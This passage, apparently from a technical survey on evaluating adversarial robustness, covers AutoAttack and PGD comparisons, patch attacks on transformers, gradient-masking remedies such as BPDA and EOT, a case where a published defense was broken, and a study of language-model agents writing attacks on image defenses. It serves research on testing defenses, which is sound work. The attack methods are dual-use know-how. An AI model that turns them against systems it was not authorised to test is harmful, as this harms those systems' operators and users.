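
AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points more than 100-step PGD did. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but the weakest model dropped the most. If a defense improves accuracy by three points under PGD, that gain could disappear under AutoAttack.

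### What RobustBench standardizes

RobustBench fixes the datasets, perturbation limits and main attack, and its maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of copying numbers from papers. Each entry lists clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. An entry carries a warning if AutoAttack's checks suggest that its result may be unreliable.

RobustBench also restricts which models may enter. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimization loop during prediction, because these features often stop standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. The rule is sensible for a leaderboard, but it means that AutoAttack's good record comes from models without these features. Evaluators can't assume that AutoAttack is equally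 reliable on defenses that RobustBench would exclude.

Transformers do well on the ImageNet leaderboard. Reznik and colleagues found that seven of its 24 highest-ranked $L_\infty$ models in February 2025 were Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L, smaller versions of the two, or systems built on them. On the 1,000 images above, Swin-L led ConvNeXt-L by 2.2 points, which is a small gap because sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.5 points.

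Convolutional networks are ahead on smaller images. In April 2026, the best transformer on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard was XCiT-L12, in ninth place with 35.08% robust accuracy, while a wide convolutional network led with 42.66%. The leading model was trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, so the 7.6-point gap isn't due to architecture alone.

The column for the best known attack turns out to matter a great deal. MeanSparse is a defense that modifies an already robust network by suppressing small variations in its internal features. Its developers added it to the leading convolutional network on each of the CIFAR leaderboards:

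| Leaderboard | Original network, best known attack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add 1.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy is lower under a version of APGD that replaces MeanSparse's operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Using these lower figures, RobustBench lists the modified network 0.6 points below the original on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 below on CIFAR-100. A defense can therefore show gains on two datasets under the standard attack, and those gains can disappear under one adapted attack. Testing on the second dataset did not expose the problem because AutoAttack had the same weakness on both.

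### More steps can reorder the models

Large comparisons often use less thorough attacks because they cover many models. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the results. They froze 42 pretrained image encoders (the part of a model that turns an image into a vector) and trained a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes on each. They then attacked 994 images using 10-step and 200-step PGD with an $L_2$ limit of 0.25, running each attack five times at each of two step sizes.

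Survival is the share of initially correct images on which the correct class still beats its closest original competitor after the attack. For the standard ViT-B/16, it fell from 60.1% under 10 attack steps to 8.4% under 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points. With losses this different, ViT-B/16 could lead by 49 points at 10 steps and still trail at 200. In a separate check, ViT-B/16's survival fell from 8.2% at 200 steps to 5.9% at 500, so even 200 steps slightly overestimated its robustness.

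The 10-step survival rate gave no hint of which models would collapse. Across the 42 encoders, its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. But the 10-step attack produces more information than the survival rate, and Huang and colleagues found a use for it. For each image they record four numbers:

- $M$, the margin, meaning the lead of the correct class over its closest competitor on the clean image
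- $L$, the largest drop in that lead which the gradient at the clean image predicts within the limit
- $D_1$, the drop that one gradient step actually causes
- $D_k$, the largest drop found with $k$ steps of PGD, counting the one-step result as a candidate

Dividing by $L$ puts all models on the same scale and gives three quantities:

$$\lambda=\frac{M}{L},\qquad \kappa=\frac{L-D_1}{L},\qquad \rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}.$$

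The slack $\lambda$ is how large the original lead was. The shortfall $\kappa$ is how far the single step fell below the prediction, and the drift $\rho_k$ is how much more the iterated attack achieved. The lead after the attack, in the same units, is

$$m_k=\frac{M-D_k}{L}=\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho_k,$$

and the image survives if $m_k$ is positive.

Suppose the correct class leads by 6, the gradient predicts a drop of 4, one step causes a drop of 2.8, and ten steps cause a drop of 4.4. Then $\lambda=1.5$, $\kappa=0.3$, $\rho_{10}=0.4$ and $m_{10}=0.4$, so the image is still classified correctly. If 200 steps cause a drop of 6.4, the drift $\rho$ rises to 0.9 and $m$ falls to −0.1, so the image is misclassified. Of $\lambda$, $\kappa$ and $\rho$, more steps can change only $\rho$, because the other two depend on the clean image and the single step.

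Median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the later loss of survival. These are six of the transformers:

| Encoder | Median drift after 10 steps | Survival lost from 10 to 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 points |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 points |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 points |
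| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 points |

A plausible reason is that high drift means the attack was gaining by leaving the direction of the first gradient. On 600 saved attacks, drift had a correlation of +0.982 with the gain from moving sideways. Finding a good curved path takes many steps, so a ten-step attack probably stops partway. The correlation also held for 11 other encoders (+0.882) and for $L_\infty$ attacks (+0.819). But many of the 42 encoders are closely related, and when Huang and colleagues resampled whole families, the 95% interval was +0.42 to +0.95.

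Huang and colleagues report that the attack takes 2.15 GPU-hours with 10 steps and 41.03 with 200. An appendix gives these figures as the range of times for single encoders, but the first reading fits better, since 20 times as many steps should take about 20 times as long. If only 11 of the 42 encoders can get the long attack, choosing those with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points. Choosing those with the highest survival finds five, about as many as a random draw would. If every encoder takes equally long to attack, the two-stage procedure takes about 13 GPU-hours instead of 41. It misses six of the 17, so it suits a first screening better than a final comparison.

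A weak attack doesn't always flatter a defense. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in two ways, once to make its loss more nearly linear around each image and once to reduce drift while preserving slack:

| Model | Survival, 10 steps | Survival, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained for local linearity | 72.1% | 33.2% |
| Trained for low drift | 73.1% | 37.9% |

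The two defenses improve on the undefended model by 11 and 12 points under the ten-step attack, and by 25 and 30 points under the longer one. The gap between the defenses also grows from one point to almost five. The ten-step attack missed most of the undefended model's failures, so it understated how much the defenses help.

It's unclear how far these results carry over to adversarially trained models at the usual perturbation limits. Four such encoders lost no accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps, but the $L_2$ limit of 0.25 is tiny for an ImageNet-sized image. Spread evenly, it changes each color value by a sixth of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. A robust model may favor the correct class by so much that no attack within that limit comes close to changing its prediction. An evaluator can settle this for a given model by plotting accuracy against the number of steps, using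 the perturbation limit in the robustness claim, and stopping when several doublings of the step count make no difference.

### Patches and the spread of attention

An attacker with a printer can't adjust every pixel of a scene, but may be able to put a sticker in it. Patch attacks model this by letting the attacker change one region arbitrarily and nothing else. If the mask $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the attacked image is

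$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $p$ is the patch. The perturbation limit is the size of the region. PGD still works, without the limit on individual values. For a patch that must work in the physical world, attackers average the loss over random positions, rotations, sizes and lighting conditions.

Such a patch can affect the entire image because global attention lets every token draw on every other, whereas a convolutional layer mixes only neighboring positions. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel squares has 196 tokens, so each has a weight of 0.5% if all attention scores are equal. If the attacker raises one token's score to 8 above the rest, its weight becomes 94%. If that happens for every query, nearly the whole output of the layer comes from the patch.

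Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, measured how patch attacks affect models that label every pixel. They put a 150 by 150 pixel patch in the lower right corner of the image and optimized it to make the model output a false map of the scene. They scored the attack by the overlap between the model's output and that false map, so a higher score means a more successful attack. The overlap was 5.9% for ConvNeXt (no attention), 29.3% for a Swin model (attention only within local windows) and 74.6% for a ViT.

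These models differ in more than attention, but two further results support the same conclusion. A convolutional ResNet-50 with a global attention layer on top reached 40.4%, while PoolFormer, a transformer-like model that replaces attention with averaging, reached only 9.6%. Yuan and colleagues propose a defense that squashes the attention scores into a range from 0 to $\log\frac{(N-1)T}{1-T}$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, so that the softmax can give no token a weight above $T$. Combined with randomly dropping parts of the attention matrix, this reduced the overlap by up to about 20 points in models with global attention.

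Yuan and colleagues also point to earlier work on image classification in which global attention was the more robust kind against attacks that change every pixel. They suggest that a classifier can recover from local damage by using evidence from elsewhere in the image, whereas segmentation requires correct predictions everywhere. A ranking of architectures under $L_\infty$ attacks may therefore be reversed under patch attacks, so claims about "robust attention" should specify the type of attack.

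Attack effort is as easy to overlook with patch attacks as with PGD. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) optimized patches with realistic fabric creases against four ViT-B/16 models that decide whether a picture shows a person. Attack success ranged from 40.04% for a model pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k to 99.97% for one pretrained with DINO, and they suggest that the larger pretraining dataset made the first model more resilient. But they also optimized the patch for that model for the fewest steps, 3,024. The patch for the model pretrained on ordinary ImageNet was optimized for 4,015 steps and had a success rate of 66.40%, so optimizing the first patch for more steps might close part of the gap.

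The patches in that test took up 30–60% of the image size and could land anywhere, including on the person. Testing a plain gray patch of the same size would show how much of the success comes from simply covering people. Cools and colleagues also count every missed person as a success, even one the model would have missed without a patch.

### Segmentation and detection

In semantic segmentation, the model assigns a class to each pixel, so the natural attack loss is the average cross-entropy over all pixels. But the attack can keep raising this loss on pixels that are already misclassified, which uses up its limited changes without causing new errors. Better attacks give more weight to pixels that are still classified correctly, at least in the early steps.

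The usual metric for semantic segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either, then averages the results over the classes. If a scene has 80 road pixels and 20 sign pixels and the model labels all of them road, pixel accuracy is 80%, but mIoU is 0.4, the average of 0.8 for road and 0 for sign. An attack that erases only small objects therefore lowers mIoU much more than pixel accuracy.

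Undefended models do very badly under attack. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports that a segmentation attack limited to 8/255 reduced the mIoU of a segmentation model built on DINOv2 ViT-S/14 from 0.420 to 0.010 on ADE20K, a standard set of labeled scenes.

Object detectors output boxes, each with a class and a confidence, so an attacker can choose among several losses. One lowers the confidence of all correct boxes so that the detector misses the objects, another raises the confidence of false boxes, and a third shifts boxes or changes their classes. Detection transformers such as DETR produce a fixed number of candidate boxes and match them to the true objects during training. An attack that uses the training loss has to redo this matching as the image changes, or it will keep targeting candidates that no longer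 correspond to any object.

Detection papers usually report average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold falls. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. Evaluators average AP over the classes, and often over several overlap thresholds.

Attacks with different effects can lower AP by the same amount. Suppose a set of images contains ten people, and a detector finds eight of them with no false boxes, for an AP of 0.8. If an attack makes the detector miss four of those eight, AP falls to 0.4. If the attack instead adds eight false boxes with higher confidence than the correct ones, precision is only 8/16 when recall reaches its maximum of 0.8. With the usual smoothing of the precision-recall curve, AP is then 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 0.4. Evaluations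 should report missed objects and false boxes separately, since the first could make a driverless car hit someone and the second could make it brake for no reason.

### One encoder, several tasks

Many applications now add a small task-specific part to the same public encoder. An attacker who knows the encoder can then ignore the rest. Silva and colleagues attack it without labels and without knowing the task. Their method changes the image so that tokens attend to different places than before, which it measures by multiplying the clean and attacked attention weights entry by entry and adding up the products. At the same time, it pushes the encoder's output vector away from its clean value. (The printed formula would pull the vector closer, which must be a slip in the sign.)

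| Task and encoder | Measure | Clean | Encoder attack | Attack made for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning, CLIP ViT-L | CIDEr, similarity to human captions | 1.29 | 0.07 | — |
| Segmentation, DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | mIoU | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Depth estimation, DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | error (higher is worse) | 0.49 | 1.46 | 2.60 |

All three results are for a limit of 8/255. In ordinary classification at 2/255, the attack succeeded on 97.4% to 98.4% of images, only slightly less often than PGD with access to the labels. Disturbing attention worked better than disturbing the output vector for segmentation but worse for classification and retrieval, perhaps because those last two tasks depend less on where things are in the image.

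Silva and colleagues attacked a CLIP transformer and found that the attack transferred poorly to other models. When they passed the adversarial images to three other vision-language models, the first caption retrieved was wrong in only 2.4% to 6.4% of cases.

Extra tasks give an evaluator less evidence when they all use one frozen encoder. A defense inside that encoder may help in classification, segmentation and depth estimation for the same reason, just as a weak attack on it may fail in all three. Tasks on separately trained encoders are more independent. It is also useful to run both kinds of attack, because depth estimation would look much more robust if the encoder attack were the only test, whereas in segmentation the encoder attack was slightly stronger.

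### Judging robustness from gradients

In 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed supplementing attacks with a measurement that needs none. Their starting point is that the gradients of robust models tend to follow the visible structure of an image, such as the outline of a face, while those of fragile models look more like noise. Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA) turns this into a score. It computes the gradient for an image once, using the model's own prediction as the label, and keeps little more than the sign of each entry. It then extracts an edge map $B$ from the result and another, $A$, from the image itself. One version of the score is their overlap,

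$$\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

averaged over about ten images, which can be any public photographs.

Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of 38 models with rankings by 50-step PGD. For each pair of models, they checked whether both methods put the same one first. Random guessing would agree with PGD on half the pairs. The version of SGA that uses no robustness data agreed with PGD on 83.7% of pairs on average: about 96% for classifiers under $L_2$ attacks, 87% for classifiers under $L_\infty$ attacks, 78% for CLIP-like models and 73% for chatbots that take images. Scrambling the positions of the gradient entries cut the average to 62.1%, so their spatial pattern carries information. SGA took 18 seconds for 14 classifiers.

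SGA's ranking is accurate enough to decide which of 50 checkpoints to attack first, but not to confirm a defense's gain. SGA reverses the order of about 12 of the 91 pairs in the pool of 14 $L_\infty$ classifiers, while PGD and AutoAttack disagree on three. The score also doesn't take the perturbation limit as input, so it gives the same ranking for every limit, although Scionis and colleagues found that actual robustness rankings change with the limit.

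The method did worse on some transformers. Within groups of similar architecture, agreement was perfect for ConvNeXt and Swin models but only 78% to 94% for ViT and XCiT models. Wang and colleagues link this to the way these models' gradients break up along patch borders. However, the evidence for a difference between architectures is weak, because most groups had two or three models and the paper reports the best of 4,608 settings of the method for each group. With that many settings, some would probably put three models in the right order by luck.

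Among seven CLIP-like models, ViT-L-14_TeCoA4 ranked first under PGD but usually fifth under SGA. Moving only this model to fifth place would raise the agreement between the two rankings on one set of photographs from 80% to 97%. Wang and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the two methods may capture different properties. Another possibility is that one run of 50-step PGD was too weak for this model, which a longer attack or AutoAttack could test. If accuracy fell sharply under the stronger attack, the PGD result would have been inflated and SGA's lower ranking would be justified. If it didn't, SGA's low score would most likely be an error, since misaligned gradients do not themselves cause wrong predictions.

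## Adapting the attack to the defense

A gradient-based attack can fail because the model is robust or because of gradient masking, where adversarial images still exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. MeanSparse was a mild case of gradient masking. Its small gains under AutoAttack disappeared once the attack used a smoother gradient. Other defenses have lost nearly all their claimed robustness this way.

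The rules for detecting overstated robustness come mostly from three papers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defenses from one machine-learning conference, all claiming white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew on such experience to write a checklist for evaluating defenses. By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested 13 defenses and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. Developers had often reused an attack that broke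 an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

### How gradients fail, and the remedies

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defense isn't differentiable. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. Adding 8/255 raises it above 0.7 and changes the seventh digit to 1. But the code doesn't change between thresholds, so the gradient at 0.68 is zero and gives PGD no direction to step in.

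The remedy is to run the defense exactly as it is on the forward pass and use a smooth stand-in only when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If $g$ is the troublesome step, $h$ is the rest of the model's loss, and $s$ is a smooth function close to $g$, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x h(g(x))\approx J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla h\big(g(x)\big),$$

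where $J_s$ is the matrix of derivatives of $s$. Many defenses clean the image before classifying it, so $g(x)$ is close to $x$. Then $s(x)=x$ will do, and the attacker just takes the gradient at the cleaned image. Using the stand-in on the forward pass as well makes the attack much weaker, because it then optimizes against a different model.

To attack thermometer encoding, BPDA replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, the model's accuracy was 50% under the developers' attack and 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. The attack used in training had been too weak to make the model robust to a stronger one.

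Sometimes no stand-in is obvious. A defense called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the loss changes in jumps, and the exact gradient describes the loss only up to the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope over a wider neighborhood. Their attack reduced accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the normally trained model, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

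**Random gradients** come from defenses that add noise, drop activations or resize the image at random. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over this randomness at every step. Suppose raising a pixel value increases the loss by 0.1 per unit on average, but the slope varies normally between draws with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, while the average of 100 draws gives it 84% of the time.

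One of the nine defenses resized and padded each image at random. Its developers considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, and their strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Restarting an attack many times does not replace EOT, because each restart still follows noisy gradients.

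**Vanishing gradients** occur when a defense runs a long loop, such as repeatedly refining the image. If each of 200 passes halves the gradient, it shrinks to around $10^{-60}$ of its original size, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Gradients explode if the passes enlarge them instead. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the loop when computing the gradient. This cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, from a claimed 46% to 9%. The attacker can also write the image as $x=h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the loop leaves the outputs of $h$ unchanged, and search over $z$.

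Good gradients don't help if the attack maximizes the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One defense they broke has a detector for each class, predicts the class with the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The defense's developers had tested it with an attack that maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the scores are 5 for the correct class and 2 and 1 for the others. Adding 3 to all of them raises the attack's objective from 2 to 5 but doesn't change the prediction. A better loss picks one wrong class and maximizes its lead over all other classes, and the attack repeats this for every wrong class. With this loss, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

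### Warning signs

Some results are impossible for an attack that works properly, so they point to a problem with the attack or the gradients:

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One gradient step breaks more images than many steps | The longer attack can reach every image that one step can, so it is probably getting stuck. |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so the gradients are probably bad. |
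| Unlimited perturbation doesn't bring accuracy to 0% | The attacker could swap in an image of another class, so the search is failing. |
| More steps keep lowering accuracy | The attack hasn't converged, and the reported accuracy depends on where the evaluator stopped. |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | Useful gradients should lead to those errors much faster than chance. |

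Developers of defenses sometimes publish results that suggest their own attacks were too weak. Adversarially trained thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy under its white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images made using another model. Another defense still had accuracy above zero on handwritten digits at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same gray square.

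The absence of these signs is weaker evidence. In particular, evaluators can learn little from a failed transfer attack, because according to Tramèr and colleagues even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time. The planted-example test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* is a more direct check. One published attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. But some inadequate attacks pass the test.

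### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense for image classifiers that needs no adversarial training. It stacks noisy copies of an image at four resolutions and passes them through a convolutional network together. Linear classifiers read a prediction from each of many intermediate layers, since an attack on the final layer often leaves earlier layers correct. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions:

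1. Subtract each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores.
2. Subtract from each class's scores the highest that any layer gives it.
3. Use the third-highest remaining score for each class.

This stops one badly fooled layer from deciding the outcome.

Combinations of three such models had a reported accuracy at 8/255 of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The best figures on RobustBench at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%. With light adversarial training, the defense reached 78% and 51%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so the 72% has a standard error of about four points.

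The evaluation looked reassuring. It used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models, and when the attack could change an image freely, it produced recognizable pictures of the target class. For example, it turned a pear into two apples and a cloud into a snowy mountain. Adversarially trained models often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were useful to the attack.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its official code and reproduced the high AutoAttack scores. They then changed the attack in stages:

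| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging, retuned steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the attack. CrossMax makes gradients harder to use because the layer that supplies the third-highest score changes as the image changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this switching as an advantage against attackers. It made adversarial images harder to find, but most of them still existed.

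Noise caused the rest of the masking. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, the plot was covered in spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the noise. The original results contain a hint of this too. On CIFAR-100, the running count after both parts of AutoAttack was 37.3%, below the headline 48.2%. The headline figure seems to be the accuracy when the attacked images are run through the model again. If so, the attack had often found an image that the model misclassified with one draw of noise but not with the next.

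The recognizable pictures were misleading for a different reason. Large, unconstrained changes can follow the broad shape of the loss, while an attack limited to 8/255 has to work within its local spikes. Interpretable gradients also don't guarantee robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defense that randomly masks and reconstructs images, had them too, and Tramèr and colleagues had already cut its accuracy to 15%. The planted-example test would have helped here, since the original attack passed it only 60% of the time.

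An early version of the adaptive attack had its own error. It reduced the reported accuracy to near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that it exceeded the perturbation limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total perturbation could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table shows their corrected results. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate script.

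The corrected figures are open to some dispute. They come from 100 images, so sampling alone gives a standard error of about three points, and the larger models behind the 72% claim were never released. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version, under an adaptive attack that stays within the limit. A true figure near 20% would still be less than half of the original 48%.

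Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because the altered images fool people too. A lecture audience gave the same labels as the model, calling an altered image of a house a road and one of the sea a mountain. But the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes. Some altered images may well fool people, but this is unlikely to explain accuracy as low as 14%, since the leading CIFAR-100 model keeps 42.7% at the same limit.

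### Can software do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues said that no automated tool could evaluate every defense, because for any attack someone can build a fragile defense that stops it. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the 13 defenses they evaluated, and it only partially succeeded on two that they broke completely. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) cites a 2021 tool that automates the design of adaptive attacks, but considers adaptive attacks largely underexplored in the black-box setting.

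The argument against a fixed tool is less convincing against a language-model agent, which can read the defense's code and write a new attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested such agents on 51 real implementations of image defenses. An attack succeeded if it brought accuracy below half its clean value. The best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Stage | Defenses remaining, of 51 |
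|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Succeed with an iterated attack | 11 |

The agent failed to get a gradient for more than half of the defenses, often because their code was awkward to work with. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defenses rewritten as teaching exercises but only 6 of the 51 real ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since, so the results are more useful for showing where agents got stuck than for judging what they can do now.

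The same researchers also had trouble running published code. They found 211 papers with suitable defenses and public code, but got the code from only 46 to run after a few hours of work on each. Missing instructions and outdated libraries caused most of the failures. Other researchers may therefore never test these papers' claims, though the failures don't show that the claims are wrong. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks and defenses has become harder to evaluate, and partly attributes slow progress on small perturbations to evaluations that lack rigor.

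### When to stop

Testing can't rule out a stronger attack on a defense without a certificate, so a critic can always say that the attack wasn't adaptive enough. An evaluator can still show that further effort no longer makes the attack more successful.

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues recommends the usual test for convergence, doubling the number of attack steps. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense hasn't increased robustness if it only makes an adversarial image take ten seconds to find instead of one.

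Tramèr and colleagues said they stopped at 37% accuracy on the detector defense because the defense was simple and showed no gradient masking, its gradients were interpretable, and their attack was simple enough to trust. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. After the "Ensemble everything everywhere" case, the interpretable gradients look like the weakest of these reasons.

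Agreement between independent attacks is more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues included a second attack, which other members of the team had developed separately. It reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, within three points of the first attack's results. Using the better attack for each image reduced accuracy by only 0.4 and 0.2 points more than the first attack alone. Averaging more than 100 gradients didn't consistently help.

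The evaluator can turn these checks into a stopping rule and write it down in advance. For example, the evaluation could stop when the attack passes the planted-example test, when doubling the number of steps, restarts and averaged gradients lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, and when a second person working independently can't do noticeably better. If the developers change the defense after that, the evaluation has to start again.

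Researchers should report the threat model, the number of test images, and the settings of every attack, including those that failed, and release the code and trained model. Accuracy should count only the images that survive all the attacks. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another breaks images 31 to 70, each leaves 60% accuracy, but only 30% of the images survive both. Researchers should describe that 30% as the accuracy under the strongest attack found so far.

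### Testing modified attention

A defense that clips attention scores or reweights tokens can mask gradients much as k-winners-take-all and CrossMax do. Suppose a layer caps attention scores at $c=5$ and a token has a score of 12. Small changes to the score have no effect, so its gradient is zero. A smooth stand-in for the cap is

$$\tilde s=c-\tau\log\!\big(1+e^{(c-s)/\tau}\big),$$

where $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. Its slope at 12 is 0.0009 for $\tau=1$ but 0.20 for $\tau=5$, so it's worth trying several values.

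Reweighting can make an attack overshoot. For example, suppose a layer averages four equally weighted tokens, each with a value of 1, and drops any token more than 3 away from the median value. If the attacker raises one value to 9, the layer drops that token and the output stays at 1. The gradient with respect to that value is then zero, so a standard attack can't use it to move back within the cutoff. Raising the value only to 4 would have kept the token and moved the output to 1.75.

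For an image transformer with such a layer, a reasonable procedure is:

1. **Check the attack code.** Make sure it reproduces the released model's predictions, and that the attack works on the same model with ordinary attention.
2. **Check the gradients.** Compare them with the change in loss when you move the image slightly in both directions. Record how many tokens the layer clips or drops, and look for code that switches off gradients while computing token weights.
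3. **Attack the full defense.** Run PGD with exact gradients, many steps and a consistent loss, then AutoAttack.
4. **Smooth the backward pass.** Replace the clipping or reweighting with a stand-in there only. If the layer repeats its reweighting in a loop, also try taking gradients through just the last pass.
5. **Remove the defense and transfer.** Build adversarial images on the model with ordinary attention and the same parameters, then test them on the defended model. Use them as starting points for another attack on the full defense.
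6. **Search without gradients.** Run Square and random sampling, and include small starting perturbations that keep tokens inside the cutoff. If the layer uses randomness, average over it in every attack.
7. **Count and verify.** Treat an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Save the attacked images, check the perturbation limit against the originals with a separate script, and continue until the stopping rule is met.

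## Attacking text classifiers

PGD works on images because a pixel value can change by a tiny amount. A word can't. A transformer turns "charming" into a vector, and an attacker can compute how the loss would respond if that vector moved slightly, but the nearby points almost never belong to another word. The attacker has to jump to a different token, and over that distance the gradient is only a rough guide. HotFlip, a white-box attack, uses it to rank candidates. If $e_w$ is the vector of the current word and $e_{w'}$ that of a replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

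$$L(x')-L(x)\approx(e_{w'}-e_w)^{\top}\nabla_{e_w}L.$$

Text also lacks a natural measure of a small change. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) suggests counting the edits that turn one text into the other, but deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Distances between word vectors can also miss changes in meaning. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) found that some sets of vectors place "better" right next to "worst".

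Whether a word replacement is harmless depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that if a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would rarely change the review's sentiment.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a text attack as a combination of four parts. Their software library, also called TextAttack, lets evaluators swap each part separately:

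- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, usually by checking for any wrong class.
- The transformation proposes changes, such as synonyms or misspellings.
- The constraints reject proposals that alter the text too much.
- The search method decides which words to change first and which proposals to keep.

The paper breaks down 16 published attacks this way, and the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) extends the scheme to more of the literature.

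### TextFooler on one sentence

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, needs the model's confidence scores but no gradients. Suppose a classifier is 97% confident that this invented hotel review is positive:

> The hotel was spotless and the staff were charming.

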